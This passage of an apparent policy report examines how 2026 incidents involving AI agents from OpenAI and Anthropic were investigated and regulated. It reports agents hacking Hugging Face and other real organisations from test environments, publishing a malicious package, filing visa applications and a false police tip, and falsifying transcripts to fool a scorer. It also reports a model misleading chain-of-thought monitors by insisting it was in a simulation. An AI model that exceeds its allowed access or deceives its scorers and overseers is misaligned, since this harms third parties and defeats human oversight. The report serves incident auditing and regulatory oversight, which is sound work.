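The difference affects what a developer should do next. The developer can stop agents from copying answers by keeping the answers out of reach. But if agents try to fool whatever is judging their work, the developer has to question their results on other tests.

The accounts also give different impressions of how many agents objected. OpenAI quoted several that declined to take part but did not indicate how common this was. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. They found no agent that tried to alert a human.

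Agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report and the investigators worked almost entirely from OpenAI's data.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

An auditor usually has to consider whether a company has changed its logs, but in this case the agents had changed some of them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, that an agent had altered parts of the record so that it showed something other than what had happened.

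The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they had got the flag, so they looked for ways to make cheating appear legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check, so the deception could not have improved the agents' scores. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts as evidence.

All the alterations the team noticed were small, obvious tests. The team could not rule out subtler ones, but argued that an agent able to rewrite its record without a trace would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind. That argument is reasonable, but it assumes the team could spot such attempts. Its search had missed a known case by the agent that founded the message board, so 96 is best read as a minimum.

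The chain of thought helped the team a great deal because agents often wrote openly in it about their plans to alter the record. The team found no evidence that the agents had manipulated the reasoning itself. If training taught models to leave bad intentions out of their reasoning, as METR feared in its reviews of Anthropic, investigators would lose one of the best ways to find false entries in a transcript.

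The message board evidence had a similar weakness, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the computers that held it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages before then, but never saw one succeed, and they thought it unlikely that agents had changed the copy much. They had no transcripts from 19 July, which fell outside the dates OpenAI had set, so they couldn't check what had happened that day, and this also weakened the evidence about events within those dates.

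An investigator can guard against these problems by comparing several records of the same events. The team matched the board against the transcripts. It also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions to test its reconstructed timeline, which was accurate to within a few minutes. OpenAI held all of those records. A victim's records provide a more independent check, but agents had also gained deep access to some of Hugging Face's servers. Logs therefore need protection from both the agents and the people writing the report.

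### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write), and nobody could have read them all in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents searched every transcript for particular kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to spot-check the agents' work, but the messages were hard to understand without a lot of context. They also ran some searches whose results they did not have time to read properly, including one for agents evading security checks.

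Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes by the analysis agents, some only after a long delay. One agent missed a large amount of data when it drew an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis could also be too favorable to the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

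Deliberate deception by GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to rule out. The model had cooperated with other agents in the attack, so it might have protected them in its analysis. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to show its models' reasoning to a competitor.

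This weakness affects some findings more than others. OpenAI independently repeated the early test of how complete the transcripts were, and the investigators read many of the messages on the board themselves. Their figures on motives and their impression that agents rarely tried to hide from humans depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement.

### OpenAI's control and the case for accepting it

OpenAI had a great deal of control over the investigation. It chose the dates, decided how long the team could stay, and could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. It also limited the team to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The private version had more than 100, and the team paraphrased others. OpenAI commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes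 in response.

Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. But they acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. Disclosing this influence was honest, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

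In OpenAI's favour, it let outsiders in while its own investigation was still going on. It had no obvious legal duty to do so, since California officials did not think the attack required a report. It gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. It also made staff available during a crisis and twice extended the work when the investigators said their evidence was incomplete, although a company that only wanted a favourable headline could have stopped after the first visit. The investigators might have seen nothing if they had insisted on complete freedom, and they called the exercise an excellent precedent.

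These are good reasons to welcome the investigation, but they don't make up for its narrow scope. The excluded questions were largely about what OpenAI's staff knew, when they knew it and whether they should have stopped the agents sooner. OpenAI answered some of these itself, disclosing, for instance, that an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, well before the attack. That was candid, but the investigators had no authority to find out whether it had more to disclose. The published terms at least let readers see what the investigation didn't cover.

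### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had described a more ambitious kind of investigation on 28 July, the day before its staff first went to OpenAI. It wanted developers to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* had documented 44 such incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder.

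Under the proposal, investigators would first establish what happened, including which models were involved, what safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, and might ask whether a round of training had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause or only the symptom.

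This would require far more access than the team had at OpenAI. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred there. For the most thorough work, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it also sees value in quicker, narrower ones that give the public the basic facts.

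The investigation at OpenAI was the quicker kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones in the proposal, but OpenAI and the team left out questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how much further the agents might have gone.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. According to OpenAI, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company also believes that agents began sending one another unauthorised messages because it had trained them to cooperate on other tasks.

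Both explanations are plausible. To test them, an outsider would need the training records and, ideally, the model, to see whether the behaviour returned under similar conditions. OpenAI had good security reasons to encrypt the model and make it inaccessible after the attack, but this prevented the investigators from running that experiment. A developer that agreed to METR's proposal would need a secure place where outsiders could run a dangerous model without risking another escape.

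## How unreported incidents came to light at Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators at OpenAI could start from a known attack because Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion and announced it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of them, and neither had detected the attack.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

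OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review and stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, identified three breaches the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July.

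The review covered 141,006 test sessions. The breaches happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. In these exercises, as in ExploitGym, a model tries to find a flag by breaking into a fictional target. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

In four sessions, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target and attacked a real company with a similar name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used that company's credentials. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application.

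The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before finding it. Once it looked, it found the evidence within a day. PyPI's automatic defences had removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the removal did not lead anyone to trace the package to Anthropic.

### The sessions missing from the list

In August, Anthropic began assembling transcripts for METR, which it had asked to review the incidents. While assembling them, and before METR had investigated anything, Anthropic found a set of sessions with internet access that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth breach, from January 2026. Anthropic explained on 9 September that it had relied on AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

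SC Media describes the fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disabled its target by giving it a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task eight times but had no way out. It then found a third party's machine, gained administrator access with a password it found in a file, and viewed one person's private information.

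Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Recovering known incidents is a sensible test of a search, but four is a small number. A search that caught half of such incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic already knew what these four looked like, which would also have made it easier to design a search that found them.

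Another risk of using Claude to review Claude's transcripts is that the reviewer will accept the model's mistaken account of its situation. Anthropic tested some new monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 breach because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. SC Media reports that when Anthropic reran parts of the task, Mythos 5 treated only 1 percent of the responses from outside systems as signs that those systems were real. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same responses without the rest of the transcript, judged 79 percent of them real. A reviewer may therefore do better to look at what an agent did before reading its explanation.

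Anthropic's July report was also incomplete about the breaches it did disclose. It did not mention that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. It said it was encouraging that the research model stopped once it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic later reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually carried on attacking. Anthropic also withdrew its claim that the models had attacked because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, despite considerable evidence against it.

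Anthropic corrected all of this itself within six weeks and attributed the overconfident claims partly to its wish to disclose quickly. Trading some accuracy for speed is reasonable as long as someone compares the first report with the later ones.

### What METR may examine

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, and can speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks. Both sides must agree to extend it, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. In July, Anthropic was also discussing letting METR run the models involved.

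As written, these terms are much broader than the ones OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators. The additional transcripts are most useful for checking whether any breach was missed, because they let METR look for a fifth as well as study the known four.

METR had published no findings from this inquiry by early November, when the first eight weeks were ending. The Indian Express confirms that METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research was a separate project. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's report on that study, notes that METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Readers of the incident inquiry will need the same information about its redactions.

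### Why a random sample would probably have missed the breaches

An auditor who had read 1,000 of the 141,006 sessions at random, before anyone knew of the breaches, would have had about a 2 percent chance of finding at least one of the three (1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)^3, assuming each breach occupied one session). For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000 sessions, or 63 percent of the total.

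The real odds were slightly better, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four sessions, so the three breaches spanned six sessions. A sample of 1,000 sessions would have about a 4 percent chance of including at least one of the six. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to read about 55,000 sessions, and for the same chance of finding all three breaches, about 137,000.

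If none of the 1,000 sessions contained a breach, the auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than about 420 of the 141,006 did. That would help rule out a common problem, but it would not rule out rare breaches, and a single session can compromise a real company.

A targeted search can do far better. Irregular had built the exercises in the sessions with breaches, each of those sessions lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and in three of the four incidents the model had failed to reach or break into its intended target. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been stuck on impossible tasks, so an auditor who had read about that attack would have had good reason to begin with long, failed sessions. If 2,000 sessions fitted that description and included all six with breaches, reading a random half of them would find at least one breach about 98 percent of the time,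 and reading all 2,000 would find all six sessions with breaches.

A targeted search finds only what somebody thought to look for, so it is worth reading some sessions at random as well, in case there is a common problem that nobody expected.

Neither method would have found the January breach, because its session was not on the list. So an auditor has to pick sessions from another record, such as logs of traffic leaving the test network or Irregular's account of which exercises ran, and check whether each is on the list.

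If the list omits 5 percent of sessions, tracing 60 sessions picked at random from a complete record will reveal at least one omission about 95 percent of the time. If it omits only one in 1,000, the auditor needs to trace about 3,000 for the same chance. Either is far less work than reading 89,000 transcripts, since the auditor only has to check whether each session is on the list. The method requires a second record that doesn't have the same gaps as the first.

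### Visa applications and a false police tip

Anthropic said in September that it had found nothing else as serious, but it did not say how many lesser incidents there were. It then looked for those, and on 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes them. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact. It had found most of them through the review it began in July.

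Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore learned some important details from those organisations. A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department processed none of them because all were incomplete. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one.

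The accounts differ on when the visa applications were filed. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative news site PJ Media, cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. Hoefer places them "across May and August", apparently both in 2026. Anthropic told the White House that it had discovered the incidents in late September 2026. The dates matter for judging how well Anthropic monitors its models. If the official's dates are right, most of the applications went unnoticed for more than a year, but on Hoefer's account, those from August went unnoticed for less than two months.

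The dates are clearer for a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a police website for tips about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented sighting. The site's spam filter caught it before homicide investigators saw it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised the delay. Anthropic had begun its review within a week of the tip, but started with cybersecurity tests and with incidents as severe as the three breaches, and the tip fit neither category.

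Anthropic has since cut live web access for internal tests, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a unit that oversees AI, responded to the disclosures by telling developers they must report incidents immediately. The unit did not specify a penalty, according to PJ Media.

### What outsiders exposed

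In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, says OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this until Reuters did. To find the omission, an auditor would have needed to compare OpenAI's internal list of incidents with its public disclosures. A better search of OpenAI's transcripts would not have helped, since the company already knew about the takeovers.

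In another case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September. Better monitoring could shorten the delay in discovery, but the delay in reporting depended on what OpenAI decided to do once it knew.

Outside researchers can sometimes find such activity without the developer's help. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on a US Education Department website by agents that were presumably OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. An outsider may see such an attack without being able to establish whose agent carried it out.

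Government testers have better evidence because they run the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access for 122 cybersecurity challenges. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to KRDO. Most of these agents ran on Mythos 5 and the rest on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. It altered earlier records when its actions were challenged.

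That is about 8 percent of the challenges, compared with six in 141,006 sessions at Anthropic. The rates are not directly comparable because most of Anthropic's tests were meant to be sealed, while the institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out. Random sampling would have worked well at the institute's rate, since reading about 30 of the 122 transcripts would have given a 95 percent chance of finding an incident.

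Testers also have to search their own records, since their tests can cause incidents. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

| Incident | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | The victim announced it | OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended |
| Three breaches in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's own search | Up to about three months before discovery |
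| January breach by Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own search, while preparing evidence for METR | About seven months before discovery |
| Visa applications | Anthropic's own search; the State Department gave the number | Disputed |
| False police tip | Anthropic's own search | 72 days before discovery, then nine before notice |
| Wiki takeover | Journalists | OpenAI knew before Reuters reported it |
| Medicare portal access | OpenAI told the government | About two months before discovery, then about one before notice |
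| Incidents in UK tests | The government tester | The institute published on 4 August |

Half of the rows in this table come from Anthropic's own searches. This does not show that a company's own searches are the most reliable way to find incidents, because the table leaves out incidents that nobody found, and a company that never looked would not appear in it.

When more than one party publishes an account of an event, readers can look for facts that one party mentions and another leaves out. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI (the research group behind the index of model capabilities that METR used at Anthropic) and Trajectory Labs published separate reports on an event that had involved them both. Comparing such reports is a good check on the description of a known event, but it cannot reveal an event that neither party has noticed.

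### Estimating what two searches both missed

The overlap between two searches can give a rough idea of how many incidents neither has found. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals in one catch and seeing how many turn up in the next.

Suppose a developer's search finds 20 incidents and an outside search finds 15, including 10 that the developer also found. The outsiders found half of the developer's incidents. If they also found about half of the incidents the developer missed, their 15 are about half of the total, so there were about 30. The two searches found 25 different incidents, which leaves about five undiscovered. The estimated total is A × B / m, where A and B are the numbers found by each search and m is the number found by both.

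The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. If the same searches had only two incidents in common, the estimated total would be 150. With three in common it would be 100, and with one it would be 300.

A more serious problem is that some incidents are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 60 incidents, of which 20 leave an obvious trace, such as a web address in the transcript, and 40 do not. Both searches look for the trace. One finds 16 incidents and the other 15, with 12 in common. The formula gives a total of 20. The searches have found 19 different incidents, so only one appears to be missing, but 41 are. The searches agree closely because both look for the same trace, so their agreement is not evidence that they found most of the incidents.

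The formula will instead give far too high a total if one team searches mainly cybersecurity tests and another searches mainly browsing tests, because the teams will find few of the same incidents even if both are thorough.

Anthropic's figures show how easily the method could give false reassurance. Its first search found three serious breaches, and its second, of 481 million transcripts, found four, including those three. The formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none are missing. But the searches were not independent, because the same company ran both, used its own AI in the second, and already knew about all four breaches before the second search finished.

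METR's inquiry could provide a better second search if METR chooses its own transcripts and methods. A search that started from other people's records would be even more independent. PyPI had removed Mythos 5's package and Philadelphia's spam filter had caught the false tip before Anthropic knew about either. Investigators could collect records like these from software registries, website owners and security companies, then ask developers which incidents involved their agents. That might uncover an incident even if its session was missing from all of the developer's lists.

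## What regulators in California, New York and the European Union can check

METR examined Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies had accepted, and it could not compel either to answer a question, but a regulator might be able to. How much a regulator can check depends on which incidents a company must report, what the report must contain and whether the regulator may then ask for more information.

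California, New York and the European Union all have laws that require frontier developers to report serious incidents. The table shows how one report would be handled under each law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
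| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; a Code of Practice adds limits in days |
| Contents | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use | The same four items, plus anything the regulator's own rules add | A European Commission template |
| Reader | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
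| What the reader may then demand | Nothing that the law spells out | Whatever its own rules require | Documents, information and access to models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Why the attack fell below California's threshold

A developer in California has to report only a "critical safety incident". The California Legislature defined four kinds:

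- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The risk has to be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
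- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He was clearly right about the first three kinds, since nobody was hurt and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

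The fourth kind of incident is harder to rule out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law didn't apply partly because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure hacking. Agents in that test altered some of their transcripts to mislead its scorer. This qualifies only if a scorer is part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring" and the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and both points are arguable. Snow gave his answer 16 days before the outside investigators published their findings about the transcripts, so he may not have known that this was in question.

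The threshold is high because legislators raised it. An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. The Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

In practice the developer first decides whether an incident meets the fourth definition. If it reads the definition narrowly and files nothing, the state has to learn of the incident from somebody else. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have sent its own account. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

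### What California would have received

Suppose OpenAI had decided that the attack qualified. It connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, so it would have had until 4 August to report. (If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.)

A complete report under SB 53 could have been one paragraph long. OpenAI would have had to give the date, say why the incident qualified, describe it briefly and state that it involved internal use of a model. It could have left out how many agents took part, that they had tampered with their records, and that staff had discovered the agents' message board on 27 June and let the test continue. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

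The Office of Emergency Services would then have had to review that paragraph. SB 53 gives it no stated power to demand transcripts, question staff or test the model. The office can pass the report to other agencies, the Legislature or the federal government, and the attorney general can sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, according to Mission Local. SB 53 gives him no stated investigative powers either, so he is presumably relying on other laws.

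The public would not have seen the report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must send the governor and the Legislature an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Until then, even legislators know little about how the law is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

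California also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries could be the most useful documents the state gets. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model, and a good summary might have mentioned the messages that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging in training since May.

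But a developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and the office has no stated right to read the full assessments. The analysis of the bill shows that legislators removed an earlier requirement to publish them. If an official suspects that a summary is too optimistic and asks for the full assessment, the developer can refuse.

### Mistakes, lies and good faith

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

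The invented developer described earlier reported, in a document on catastrophic risk, that 10,000 test runs had produced no incidents. If its monitor had skipped the crashed runs and everyone believed the zero, the developer acted in good faith, but a court might well decide that it was unreasonable to rely on the monitor without checking how it handled crashes. If staff saw the 14 flags and wrote zero anyway, the exception would not apply. And if the developer left out another team's 2,000 runs, it could have misled its readers even though every sentence it wrote was true.

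The attorney general would need the test records and staff messages to tell these cases apart. SB 53 requires developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents, but it has no similar rule for transcripts or messages. The good-faith exception is sensible, since without it companies would have a reason to say as little as possible, but it makes the law hard to enforce without evidence of what people knew.

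The ban also might not cover a developer that understated the number of agents in a lesser incident, because that statement might not be about catastrophic risk.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is 0.005 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Developers with revenue below $500 million must report critical incidents too, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

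### New York's shorter deadline and power to write rules

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. *Senate Bill 8828* (New York State Senate, 2026), the rewritten version, copies California's four definitions. If New York's officials interpret them as California's did, an attack like the one on Hugging Face will fall below the threshold there too.

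A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of deciding that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by delaying its conclusion, and it lets a regulator check whether the company knew enough earlier. OpenAI's staff had found the message board more than three weeks before 20 July, so a regulator could have asked whether the company already knew enough before that date.

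Reports written quickly will contain more mistakes, like those in Anthropic's July account of its breaches. The RAISE Act and California's law both make amended reports optional. A regulator would learn more if developers had to file them, because it could compare each amended report with the original.

New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules, including new reporting requirements. The New York State Senate gives the example of requiring information after a critical incident. The office could therefore require a developer to follow its first report with a timeline, the test protocol and a list of the models involved. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that California's office has no comparably broad power. It is less certain that New York's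 office could also require reports of near misses, because the act itself defines a critical incident.

The act gives the office two smaller powers. Developers in New York need the office's agreement to submit summaries of internal-use risk on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas California lets them choose their own schedule. The office also decides what goes into the disclosure statement that large developers must file before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. A developer that leaves false information uncorrected faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement must name people responsible for "receiving inquiries" from government, but the act does not require them to answer.

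New York's original act would have let the attorney general read the unredacted version of a developer's safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final text requires developers to keep what they redact but gives no official an express right to see it. The office could try to restore that right by rule, since the act lets it consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

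### The EU's power to ask questions

Of the three regulators, only the EU's clearly has the power to investigate. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code of Practice, which sets more precise deadlines. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the two most relevant as five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

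Five days from 20 July would have given OpenAI until 25 July, but it was faster. OpenAI went public on 21 July, and Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

It isn't clear that the AI Act obliged OpenAI to do so. The duties in Article 55 begin when a company puts a model on the market, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased one. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree. The other agents ran on a model OpenAI had released, which helps the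 Commission's case, but they were also in an internal test, so this doesn't settle the dispute.

If the act does apply, the Commission can do a great deal. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to take these steps:

- Under Article 91, it can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false answer.
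- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. This can include access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*
- Under Article 93, it can order a provider to reduce a risk, or in extreme cases to withdraw the model from the market, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* explains.

The fines cover incorrect, incomplete and misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Because this includes incomplete answers, the Commission can fine a company for an omission without proving that anything in its answer was false. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover would be $600 million, 600 times California's limit for one violation.

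With these powers the Commission could examine what the investigators at OpenAI could not. To review the decision to let the test continue, it could request the security alert, the advice from the people on call and any related messages, if it could show that they were relevant to OpenAI's duties under the act. Under Article 92, its experts could also run the unreleased model to see whether the behaviour returned, but this would not establish whether OpenAI's account of what happened in July was accurate.

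The Commission may do all this, but nobody has to. GovAI notes that the EU regime does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or developers to tell one another what they learn.

### The first requests

The Commission used its powers within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 AI companies had received requests for information. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The 30 or more companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and what data they had trained on. Only a smaller, unnamed group had to answer questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitored their models after release.

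Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. Relying on dialogue saves work, but informal answers are weaker evidence if the company cannot be fined for getting them wrong.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered the same subjects as the safety requests from August, so they may be the same letters. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements insufficient. The legal form of the letters was not public. The Commission had not found that either company had broken the law.

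OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki in the spring, which may be a better test of the EU's checking. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

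In this case the Commission can check the facts without relying on OpenAI, because four security researchers studied the wiki's edit history and published their results. They counted 14,666 changes to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). An official could compare those numbers and dates with OpenAI's report in an afternoon and ask about any discrepancy. If the official asked under Article 91, OpenAI could be fined over its answer.

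Less encouragingly, outside researchers, rather than the AI Office, found the activity in the wiki case. TNW adds that it is hard to say which of the Code's deadlines applied, if any, because the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on 18 September with recommendations for both the American states and the EU. Most of them correspond to a problem from the summer's incidents:

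1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Together with the first change, this would have made the Hugging Face attack reportable in California with little room for argument.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI's investigators came by invitation and accepted its limits.
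4. Make it possible to tell more reliably whose agent did something. Outsiders could only presume that the agents that attacked a US Education Department website were OpenAI's.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

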